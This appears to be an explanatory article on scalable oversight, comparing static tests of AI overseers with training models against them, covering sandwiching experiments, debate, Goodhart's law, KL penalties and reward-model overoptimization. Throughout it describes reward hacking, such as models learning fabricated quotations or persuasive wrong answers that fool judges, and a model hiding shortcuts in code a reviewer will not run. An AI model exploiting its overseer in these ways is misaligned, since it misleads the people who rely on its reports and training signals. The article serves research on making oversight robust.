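# Testing AI overseers once versus training models against them

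## Sandwiching experiments and the training they stand in for

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of training a model to be aligned when human oversight is limited. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it in terms of capability, as the problem of providing labels, reward signals or critiques to systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. The overseer, which can be a person, an AI judge, or a reward model that imitates people's ratings, scores the model's outputs. Under both definitions the overseer helps shape the model, so its mistakes can become part of what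 the model learns.

Most experiments on overseers don't involve training a model. Researchers collect answers from an existing model and count how often the overseer judges them correctly. There is little real-world use to compare these results with, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using these oversight protocols in production. Whether good results carry over to training is a separate question, although the proposal these experiments take their design from was about training.

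### Cotra's proposal

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Her leading example was GPT-3, a language model trained on a lot of medical text that could probably have given better health advice than strangers on an internet forum. But when asked about an illness, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people who know less medicine than the model could get the best advice out of it, and how they would know when they had succeeded.

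She proposed to "sandwich" the model between people who are less capable than it at some task and people who are more capable. Experts might first fine-tune (further train) a coding model with their own demonstrations and feedback. People who cannot code would then try to match the result in their own way, perhaps by having other models explain technical terms or by splitting the problem into pieces small enough to judge. Translation would work similarly, with overseers who know only one of the two languages. In this design, the non-experts produce a trained model, which is compared with the one the experts trained.

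In the comments on her essay, Cotra endorsed a commenter's condition that the experts, and any data from them, stay out of training entirely. The same commenter expected sandwiching projects to yield things "designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good". Cotra agreed that this was a major problem to watch for, but doubted that the most impressive results would come from human feedback alone. Her essay had already mentioned a case in which researchers trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. They found that optimizing too hard against a reward model learned from human judgments gave repetitive and offensive summaries, and they limited this with a penalty for straying too far from human-written ones.

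### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, turned the proposal into a research programme and ran a simplified first experiment. In the full programme, non-experts try repeatedly to align a model until they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts look at the result only after that. Researchers then revise the oversight technique and repeat the process until non-experts could apply it correctly on the first attempt, with no expert to catch their errors.

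Participants in the experiment completed two question-answering tasks with help from a 52-billion-parameter chat model that often made mistakes. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, many at undergraduate or professional level. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on stories of about 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they could not read the whole story and had to rely on the model. They could question it however they liked, and could clear the conversation and start again.

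Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through a data-labelling company, five for each task. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it. Without help, one person in each group scored far above the others (84% against 57% on MMLU, 89% against 49% on QuALITY) and above the model's best result. The researchers excluded these two because someone who outperforms the model cannot represent a non-expert, so the figures below are based on four people per task.

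| Percentage of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY (5 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| People alone, majority vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 lines of reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with model, majority vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The largest gain over unaided people was 36 points on QuALITY, measured by comparing confidence-weighted majority votes from people with and without the model. A single person with the model beat the model's own best result by about 10 points on both tasks. People with the model did not reach the expert estimates on either task.

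Confidence rose along with accuracy, but by too much. When the assisted group's vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, its answer was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. If those votes had been used as rewards, about one reward in five on MMLU and one in eight on QuALITY would have gone to a wrong answer.

There is also some doubt about how the participants did well. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that on MMLU the assisted participants were significantly less likely to be right when the conversation lasted more than one turn. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this does not prove that talking to the model did harm. They suggest that part of the gain came from a simpler strategy, in which participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This strategy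 can beat both the person alone and the model alone without the person ever catching the model in an error, and its advantage shrinks as the model learns more of what the person knows.

Recchia and colleagues' own experiments support the same conclusion. In one, 192 participants questioned a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of the items. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which gave no overall advantage but did help on the items where the model was wrong. In the other, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were false. In the 2026 version of their paper, they caution that null results for such simple protocols are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. Deference is especially harmful in training, however, because an overseer who defers rewards the model for whatever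 it asserts.

### The static-model relaxation

Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that their 2022 experiment departed from Cotra's design in two ways. They used existing answer keys instead of experts. They also held the model fixed. Participants tried to reach the best answers they could by talking to the model, but they could not inspect or fine-tune it. Bowman and colleagues call this second departure the "static model" relaxation.

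They argue that success under it is evidence "nearly as strong" as success in the full experiment. Their reasoning is that if people can reliably get correct answers from a model by talking to it, the human-model team already solves the task, and for some purposes the model doesn't need to change. If someone wants a model that behaves well unaided, they can likely use the team's outputs to update it, given enough outputs and a large enough starting model.

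The first step holds for a model that doesn't change. The second depends on what "update" means. Participants succeeded partly by learning to trust this particular assistant on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked it about each answer choice as a separate true-or-false question, resetting it in between, and looked for inconsistencies. On QuALITY, some demanded a quotation from the story and checked it. These methods worked on a model that nobody had trained to get past them. If training rewards answers that survive such checks, correct answers will become more common, but so may wrong answers that stay consistent across resets. The experiment did not measure which effect would be larger, and Bowman and colleagues list the lack of further fine-tuning as a limitation of their results.

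They name another limit that bears on training. The interface revealed the correct answer after every question, so participants could learn which tactics worked. Accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work, so this feedback probably did not inflate the scores much. But people supervising a model on questions whose answers nobody knows would get no such feedback, so they could not notice when a reliable tactic stopped working.

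### Three uses of an overseer

A *policy* is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy produces outputs, an overseer scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted policy. The overseer's score is the *proxy reward*, which stands in for the quality that the developers care about. Researchers estimate that quality with a *gold score*, a more trusted measure that they use for checking but not for training.

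An overseer can take part in this process in three ways. It can label the outputs of a fixed model, as the participants did in 2022. It can provide labels that developers use to train a model once. Or it can reward a policy over many rounds, while the policy changes in response.

An invented example shows how much testing an overseer once differs from training a model against it. In 100 attempts at a set of questions, a model gives 60 correct answers, 38 plainly wrong ones, and 2 wrong ones supported by made-up quotations. The overseer approves the correct answers and rejects the plainly wrong ones, but the quotations fool it into approving the other 2.

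This overseer looks like an excellent labeller, with 98 of 100 verdicts correct. If developers train the model once to imitate the 62 approved answers, about 3% of the training examples are fabrications. The model learns to imitate these too, but the labelling ends before the model changes, so no new fabrication can be rewarded.

Repeatedly rewarding the model for the overseer's approval changes these numbers. On the questions the model cannot solve, the overseer approves only made-up quotations. Each round of training makes them more frequent there, which gives the next round more of them to reward. If this continues to the end, the model gives 60 correct answers and 40 fabrications. The proxy reward has then risen from 62% to 100% while the gold score has stayed at 60%, and the unchanged overseer is right 60 times in 100 instead of 98. Real training need not go so badly, because the model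 may also learn to solve more of the questions. But the 98% described the outputs of one policy, and reinforcement learning, unlike a single test, searches for whatever the overseer will approve and replaces that policy with another.

Developers can imitate some of this pressure without training. In *best-of-n* selection, they draw n outputs from a fixed model and keep the one that the overseer scores highest. For the best-of-20 row in the table above, a reward model picked one of twenty lines of reasoning, and the answer came from that line. This selected for a high score from the reward model, not for outputs that would convince the human participants. If a fixed model fabricates a quotation in 2% of its attempts at a question it cannot solve, a draw of 50 will contain at least one fabrication about 64% of the time, and the overseer will prefer it to the honest failures.

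*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a progress report on debate training, describes a limit to how well best-of-n can imitate reinforcement learning. Best-of-n can surface only behaviour to which the original model already gives a noticeable probability. Reinforcement learning changes the model a little at a time, so it can reach behaviour that the original model would almost never have produced. An ordinary static test, which involves no selection, gives information only about the model at the start of training.

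Researchers who do train against the overseer can watch for the divergence directly. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the current policy every 20 training steps, once with the judge that supplies the reward and once with a stronger judge from a different model family. A widening gap between the two score curves indicates trouble. A constant bias, such as a judge always being slightly too generous, doesn't affect this test because it shifts the judge's whole curve without changing the trend. The stronger judge is also a model, and the paper states that its verdicts are not ground truth.

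### Debate, consultancy and two kinds of accuracy

Many oversight experiments test one of two protocols. In *debate*, two models argue against each other before a judge, and one side's gain is the other's loss. This is meant to help a judge who could not assess an answer directly but can follow an exchange in which each side has a reason to expose the other's errors. In *consultancy*, a single model argues for an answer unopposed. Experimenters usually assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time and the correct one otherwise, so that a judge who always agrees scores 50%. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes consultancy as the stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training chat models on people's ratings.

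Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models, which would debate copies of themselves with the judge's verdict as the reward. Much of the later work instead had existing models debate and measured how well the judge did. Open consultancy, a variant in which the model picks its own side, changed in a similar way. According to Recchia and colleagues, Roger's 2024 definition had the consultant train on the judge's degree of belief, which would give it practice at persuading. Later experimenters, including Recchia and colleagues, kept the name but left out the training. They grant that a trained consultant would be harder to beat.

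*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) addresses what it calls a "more training-relevant question": whether debate gives a weak judge a better reward label for a stronger model's answer than consultancy or the answer alone does. It tests labelling with training in view, so it falls between measuring a judge and training a debater. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* said that supervisors could already reach higher accuracy with debate, but that the aim was still to train models that are themselves more accurate.

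In many protocols, one model, the *proposer*, offers a solution and another, the *critic*, argues against it. *Judge accuracy* is how often the judge's verdict on the solution is right, whereas *proposer accuracy* is how often the solution itself is right.

Suppose that before training, the proposer solves 60 problems out of 100, and the judge accepts 55 of the correct solutions and rejects 35 of the 40 wrong ones. Judge accuracy is 90%. After training, the proposer solves 75, but the critic has learned a style of attack that persuades the judge to reject correct solutions. The judge now rejects 50 of the 75 correct solutions along with all 25 wrong ones. Judge accuracy has dropped to 50% even though the proposals are better. Judge accuracy can also rise when proposals get worse. If the proposer solves only 10 problems and makes glaring mistakes on the other 90, the judge may assess all 100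 correctly.

This happened in one of the training runs in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, where the judge's verdicts got sharply worse after the first 50 steps while the proposals kept improving. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) therefore plots the reward, the judge's correctness and the accuracy of the solutions as separate curves. Which matters most depends on the use. A deployed model would typically give its proposal with no debate afterwards, so its users would depend on proposer accuracy. Static tests, including the 2022 sandwiching experiment, mostly report how often the overseer, with whatever help it has, reaches the right answer, which is closer to judge accuracy.

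### A sandwiching study that adds training

Researchers still use sandwiching, on harder tasks and with fewer people. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, apply it to someone who wants a website but cannot write a professional specification for one. A strong model must write the requirements document. An interaction agent splits the job into a tree of small decisions and gives the user simple choices. The user can also answer that a question doesn't concern them or that they don't understand it. The researchers built the target documents from real websites, and their gold score is the share of the target's individual requirements that the finished document satisfies.

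The first part of the study is a static test. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the documents, the score rose from 0.359 after free-form conversation to 0.554 with the structured questions. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose less, from 0.565 to 0.618. In these 37 test cases, one language model played the non-expert and another did the scoring. One human user worked through ten further cases, and the scores also rose as the interaction went on.

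Zhou and colleagues then train the interaction agent on the simulated user's feedback, which the 2022 experiment did not do. The agent loses points in proportion to how often the user replies that a question is of no concern. On the two sections of the document used in training, the gold score rose from 0.606 to 0.628 and from 0.554 to 0.590. Of the three held-out sections, two fell slightly (0.539 to 0.522, and 0.524 to 0.496) and one rose slightly. The average rose from 0.527 to 0.536. When GPT-5 wrote the document and updated the tree instead, the average rose from 0.616 to 0.629, and no section's score fell.

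So a weak overseer's reactions can serve as a reward without ruining the result, at least over a run of about 60 steps. That is mild pressure, and the reward has an obvious gap, since it doesn't penalize the agent for asking a question that the user cares about but that yields no new information. The agent also asked fewer questions as training went on, which the researchers count as efficiency. A larger improvement, to an average of 0.559, came only when they added a reward computed from the target document, which is the kind of expert knowledge that Cotra's design keeps out of training.

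## How training magnifies an overseer's errors

The overseer that accepted made-up quotations became less accurate during training, although its standard never changed. This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known later wording is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. An overseer's score is such a measure, and training puts pressure on it.

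### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms behind the law, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. Suppose people rate answers, and each rating is the answer's true quality plus a random error that depends on how tired the rater is. The answers with the highest ratings will tend to be good ones that also got lucky, so their quality is lower than their ratings suggest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the shortfall when quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. An answer rated s points above average has an expected quality of

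s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

points above average, where Var is the variance. If the two variances are equal, half of every extra point is luck. The other half is real, so selecting harder for the rating still raises quality, only more slowly than the ratings suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest of the four, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest to beat, since someone who knows how noisy the ratings are can discount them.

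*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If a reward model learns from data in which longer answers are always better, it may reward length without limit, even where extra words no longer help. They had seen trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. This form is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply outside the observed range.

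*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the score and the quality are correlated but neither causes the other. Suppose careful writers tend to be right and to cite their sources. An overseer that learns from their answers may give points for citations. Training against that overseer can then add citations to a model's answers without adding the care that helped the writers be right.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with the story, perhaps only a legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras until people began breeding them for the money. In AI oversight, an example would be a model that can predict which parts of its code a reviewer will run and puts its shortcuts in the other parts. Gao and colleagues thought the models they used in 2022 were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their findings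 might not hold for models capable of them.

### KL divergence and the regularized optimum

All four effects grow as training moves the policy away from its starting point. Researchers usually measure that movement by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. If π₀(y) is the probability that the starting policy gives to an output y, and π(y) the probability that the optimized policy gives to it, then

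KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. A policy that drops half of its original outputs, by probability, and doubles the rest has moved log 2, or about 0.69 nats. An output adds a lot to the total only if the new policy produces it often and the old one rarely did.

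Developers commonly train a policy to maximize its average reward minus a penalty of β × KL(π‖π₀). The penalty weight β sets the optimization pressure, and a smaller β means more pressure. This objective has an exact solution, which both Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, use as a starting point:

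π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here r(y) is the reward for output y, and Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective is β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*). The first term is constant, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

Under the ideal policy, each output's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Because the reward is in the exponent, a small advantage in reward can make up for a very low starting probability when β is small.

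### A judge that starts at 89% accuracy

Suppose that on every question in a set, 60% of a model's answers are correct, 39% are plainly wrong, and 1% are wrong but persuasive. A judge approves 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the plainly wrong ones, and 99% of the persuasive wrong ones. On a static test, it correctly approves or rejects 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.39 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.891 of the answers, so its accuracy is about 89%.

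If the reward is the judge's probability of approval and β is 0.1, the exponential factors are e⁹ ≈ 8,103 for correct answers, e¹ ≈ 2.72 for plainly wrong ones and e⁹·⁹ ≈ 19,930 for persuasive ones. Multiplying by the starting shares gives about 4,862, 1.06 and 199, which add up to about 5,062. Optimizing against the flawed judge has therefore made the model much better, with 96% of outputs now correct, 4% persuasive errors and almost none plainly wrong.

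At β = 0.02, the factors are e⁴⁵ for correct answers, e⁵ for plainly wrong ones and e⁴⁹·⁵ for persuasive errors. Dividing all three by e⁴⁵ gives 1, almost 0 and e⁴·⁵ ≈ 90. The weights are then 0.60, almost 0 and 0.90, so 40% of outputs are correct and 60% are persuasive errors.

| | Start | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| Plainly wrong | 39% | 0.02% | about 0% |
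| Persuasively wrong | 1% | 3.9% | 60.0% |
| Mean approval (proxy reward) | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Judge accuracy | 89.1% | 86.5% | 36.6% |
| KL divergence from start, in nats | 0 | 0.50 | 2.29 |

As with the made-up quotations, the judge's accuracy falls only because the mix of answers changes. In the middle column, accuracy drops slightly even though the answers improve, because the judge still rejects a tenth of correct answers and has hardly any easy errors left to catch.

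Mean approval rises from column to column, so it can't be used to detect when correctness starts to fall. The share of correct answers peaks at about 97%, near β = 0.15, and then falls as approval keeps rising. If β approached zero, approval would approach 99% and the share of correct answers would approach zero.

The example assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which real training may not, and that the model learns no new skill. The collapse at β = 0.02 comes from a 9-point difference in approval between persuasive errors and correct answers, not from either simplification. The persuasive errors are so rare that they barely affect a static test.

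### Low error and high regret

We can work out mathematically whether better accuracy can rule out such a collapse. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) compare two quantities. The first is the reward model's expected error, which is the average gap between learned and true reward on the kind of data the model was trained on. The second is the *regret* of the policy that maximizes the learned reward, which is how far that policy falls short of the best possible one by the true reward, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call the combination of low error and high regret an *error-regret mismatch*.

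Their first result is reassuring. If the data give every possible output some probability, then for any level of regret that the developers will tolerate, there is an error low enough to guarantee it. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper includes the bound. The guarantee holds if the expected error ε satisfies

ε < ((1 − γ)/√2) × (range J / range R) × D_min × L.

L is the regret that the developers will tolerate, and D_min is the probability of the rarest situation and action in the data. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Range R is the gap between the highest and lowest reward for a single step, and range J is the gap between the best and worst policies' total reward. The terms in γ, J and R multiply to at most 1, so the average error ε must be below about 0.7 × D_min × L. If the rarest answer has a probability of one in a million and the tolerable regret is 0.1, ε must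 be below 0.00000007. Language models can produce answers far rarer than one in a million. The bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof could not relax it much.

The second result, however, is that for any fixed error, no matter how small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can stay within that error and still produce a policy with large regret. This can happen whenever a bad policy's outputs are rare enough in the data. Suppose that one harmful style of answer makes up one in 10,000 examples. If a reward model gave that style the highest possible reward but was perfect on everything else, its average error would be at most 0.0001. A policy that maximized this reward without restraint would use only the harmful style. Fluri's example is a chatbot that learns to refuse dangerous requests in ordinary text, but whose reward model was never trained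 on harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space.

Collecting more varied data may not solve this. If 100 bad policies have outputs that do not overlap, at least one of them must account for no more than 1% of any dataset. An overseer with a permitted error of 1% could misjudge all of that policy's outputs, so no data distribution is safe. A language model can surely give bad answers in more than 100 styles.

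*Distribution shift* links the two results. Expected error is an average over the training data, while regret depends on the outputs the policy ends up producing. In ordinary machine learning, a low test error indicates good performance because the test data and later inputs come from the same distribution. Optimization breaks that condition by moving the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates, some of which may be absent from the reward model's training data.

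This worst-case analysis shows that a reward model with low error can still be dangerous, but it doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce such a model. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that it is still unknown how many of the errors seen in practice have this cause.

### What a KL penalty fixes

A penalty on KL divergence limits the shift. In the judge example, a persuasive error becomes more likely than a correct answer only when its advantage in reward exceeds β × log(p/q), where p and q are the starting probabilities of the correct answer and the persuasive error. The advantage is 0.09 and log(0.60/0.01) is about 4.1. At β = 0.1 the required advantage is 0.41, so the correct answer remains more likely. At β = 0.02 the required advantage is only 0.08, so the persuasive error becomes more likely.

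Making persuasive errors 100 times rarer only about doubles the optimization pressure needed for them to overtake correct answers. If these errors started at 0.01% instead of 1%, they would overtake correct answers at a β of about 0.010 instead of 0.022.

Fluri and colleagues prove that, for any penalty weight, the trained policy is better than the starting one if the reward model's error is small enough, unless the starting policy was already optimal for the penalized true objective. But they also prove that, in reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty, a reward model can predict people's choices accurately on the starting policy's outputs and still lead to a policy with high regret. This can happen if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. One reason is that a reward model learns from comparisons, where a misjudged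 answer counts as one wrong prediction no matter how extreme its score is, but the size of that score matters a great deal when the policy is trained.

The frequency of extreme scores therefore matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, that is, on how quickly large errors become rare. They distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which too much optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. Harm is more likely when errors have long tails.

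In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) apply the same idea to KL penalties. If the reward is *heavy-tailed*, a policy can get a very high average reward with little KL divergence from the policy it started as. Suppose one output in a million mistakenly gets a reward of 10,000. Raising its frequency to one in a thousand adds about 10 to the average reward but increases the KL divergence by only about 0.006 nats. The other 99.9% of outputs stay as they were, so the policy is practically no better than before. They call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty enough raises the optimal policy's true quality to any desired level.

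Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat roughly followed a normal distribution, which has light tails. They also searched for sequences with very high scores, but using the best one in 1% of outputs would have raised the average reward by only about 0.03, while adding 13 nats of KL divergence. So the extreme case did not appear in these models, although they warn that future sources of reward could have heavier tails. They also doubt the independence assumption, which seems to fail in practice.

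The judge in the example gives an approval probability, which cannot exceed 1, so its errors have no heavy tail and catastrophic Goodhart cannot happen. Correctness still fell to 40% because the judge's largest errors all occurred on wrong answers. A bounded reward prevents huge reward gains at almost no distance from the original model, but it does not prevent the slower decline in correctness that comes from optimizing further.

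### The 2022 scaling laws

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, were the first to measure this decline systematically. Tracing the curves would have taken too many human ratings, so they replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It compared pairs of answers to produce 100,000 labels, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the results. They set the starting policy's average score to zero, so the gold score measures improvement over that policy.

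They applied pressure in two ways, by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning. For best-of-n they did not have to measure the KL divergence, because they used a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

An output's rank u is the share of the starting policy's outputs that score lower. For a random output, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n outputs, u has the density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence of the second distribution from the first is the average of log(n × uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which is log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 1,000 outputs therefore moves the policy by about 6 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 moves it by about 10.

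With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold scores:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d × (a₁ − b₁ × d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a₂ − b₂ × log d)

R(d) is the gold score at distance d. The constants a₁ and a₂ set how fast the score rises at first, and b₁ and b₂ set the strength of the decline. Each constant may depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data used to train it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a₁/(2b₁) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = a₂/b₂ − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

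They attribute the decline mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Regressional error alone, of the kind in their formula, would make the gold score lag behind the proxy reward but never fall.

Larger proxies gave better results. As proxies grew, b₁ and b₂ shrank smoothly while a₂ stayed almost constant, so quality under reinforcement learning improved at about the same rate at first but peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

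Their other findings were less expected:

- **Policy size:** They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. A more capable model did not exploit the proxy any faster.
- **KL penalty:** A penalty did not raise the gold score available at a given KL divergence. It made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.
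- **Method:** Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same improvement, and also to reach the same decline. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the pressure that two different methods apply. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

The synthetic design leaves out the errors people make when they are fooled into giving wrong labels, because it treats the gold model's verdicts as correct by definition. The curves therefore show how a proxy departs from the gold model it learned from, but don't measure any gap between that gold model and what people want.

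### What later work confirmed and changed

The best-of-n formula turned out to be an upper limit, not an exact value. Beirami and colleagues describe a model with only two possible outputs, each produced half the time. Always choosing the better one moves the model by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely output is well below 1, because the draws then rarely include the same output twice. Long, varied answers usually meet this condition, but short verdicts and multiple-choice answers don't.

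Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in three methods, including *direct preference optimization* (DPO), that train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, used seven penalty weights, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Under weak penalties, the policies often performed best after training on a quarter of the data. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data don't favour the logarithmic form.

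Their results on model size differed from those of 2022. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, overoptimized much less. But in DPO the policy is also its own reward model, so a larger model is also a better proxy. This fits the earlier finding that larger proxies withstand more optimization.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) also separates judge size from policy size, using judges that write their verdicts as text. Policies wrote stories, a judge chose the better of two, and a fixed 32-billion-parameter model provided the gold score as an Elo rating, which summarises wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. Larger judges again helped, even when they were larger than the policy. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, the best judge had 14 billion. The trend was less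 regular for judges that reasoned before answering. In that group, a judge with 8 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 14 billion.

The same study casts doubt on the 2022 finding about policy size. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the two smallest policies kept improving until near the end of training, which lasted about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion one around step 130. Larger policies may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner. With judges that answered directly, though, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. The comparison with 2022 is also imperfect because Gao and colleagues located the peak by KL divergence rather than training steps, and a larger policy may change more in each step.

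Raychev and colleagues also varied the penalty weight β from 0.1 down to 0.002. The weakest penalty gave the highest peak gold rating, 1,122, compared with 357 for the strongest. This is consistent with the idea that a penalty mostly acts like stopping training early. Over a run of about 260 steps, the strongest penalty kept the policy so close to its starting point that the policy missed most of the available improvement. A longer run might favour a stronger penalty.

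Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, fill a gap in the original study, which had no clean law for the amount of preference data. They model a prompt's possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of quality, and prove that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. When K is small, this is the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues saw at the start of their curves. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further movement cannot help, because the comparisons contain no more information about which responses are good. The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data.

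The test used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score closely followed √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact square-root form. If the peak improvement is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases it by only about 40%.

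This law complements the 2022 curves. It gives a ceiling that flattens, whereas the earlier curves also describe how quality falls when a policy is optimized too far. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy, and their labels came from a model rather than from people. Their result is best understood as a limit on what a given amount of feedback can support.

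### Early stopping

If quality rises and then falls, stopping at the peak would avoid the decline, but finding the peak takes some information about true quality, such as a gold score. In the judge example, the peak is near β = 0.15, where 97% of answers are correct. Someone who saw only the judge's approval could not find that point, because approval is about 0.90 there and keeps rising. They couldn't find it from the KL divergence either, because the best distance depends on the proxy and its data.

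In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied small artificial environments, such as grids, where the true and proxy rewards are both known. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward fell at some point as optimization of the proxy continued.

They explain this geometrically, representing a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. All possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to a direction across it. While the policy is moving through the interior, following the proxy also raises the true reward if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the policy reaches a side, it can only slide along it, which may lower the true reward.

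This suggests a rule for developers who know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. They can stop training as soon as the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below a threshold that depends on θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping there avoids a fall for every true reward within that angle, and it did so in all their experiments. Because the rule stops when any of the possible true rewards might start to fall, it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. If developers set θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as without the rule. One way to estimate θ is to ask experts to judge some outcomes, which amounts to collecting gold scores in advance.

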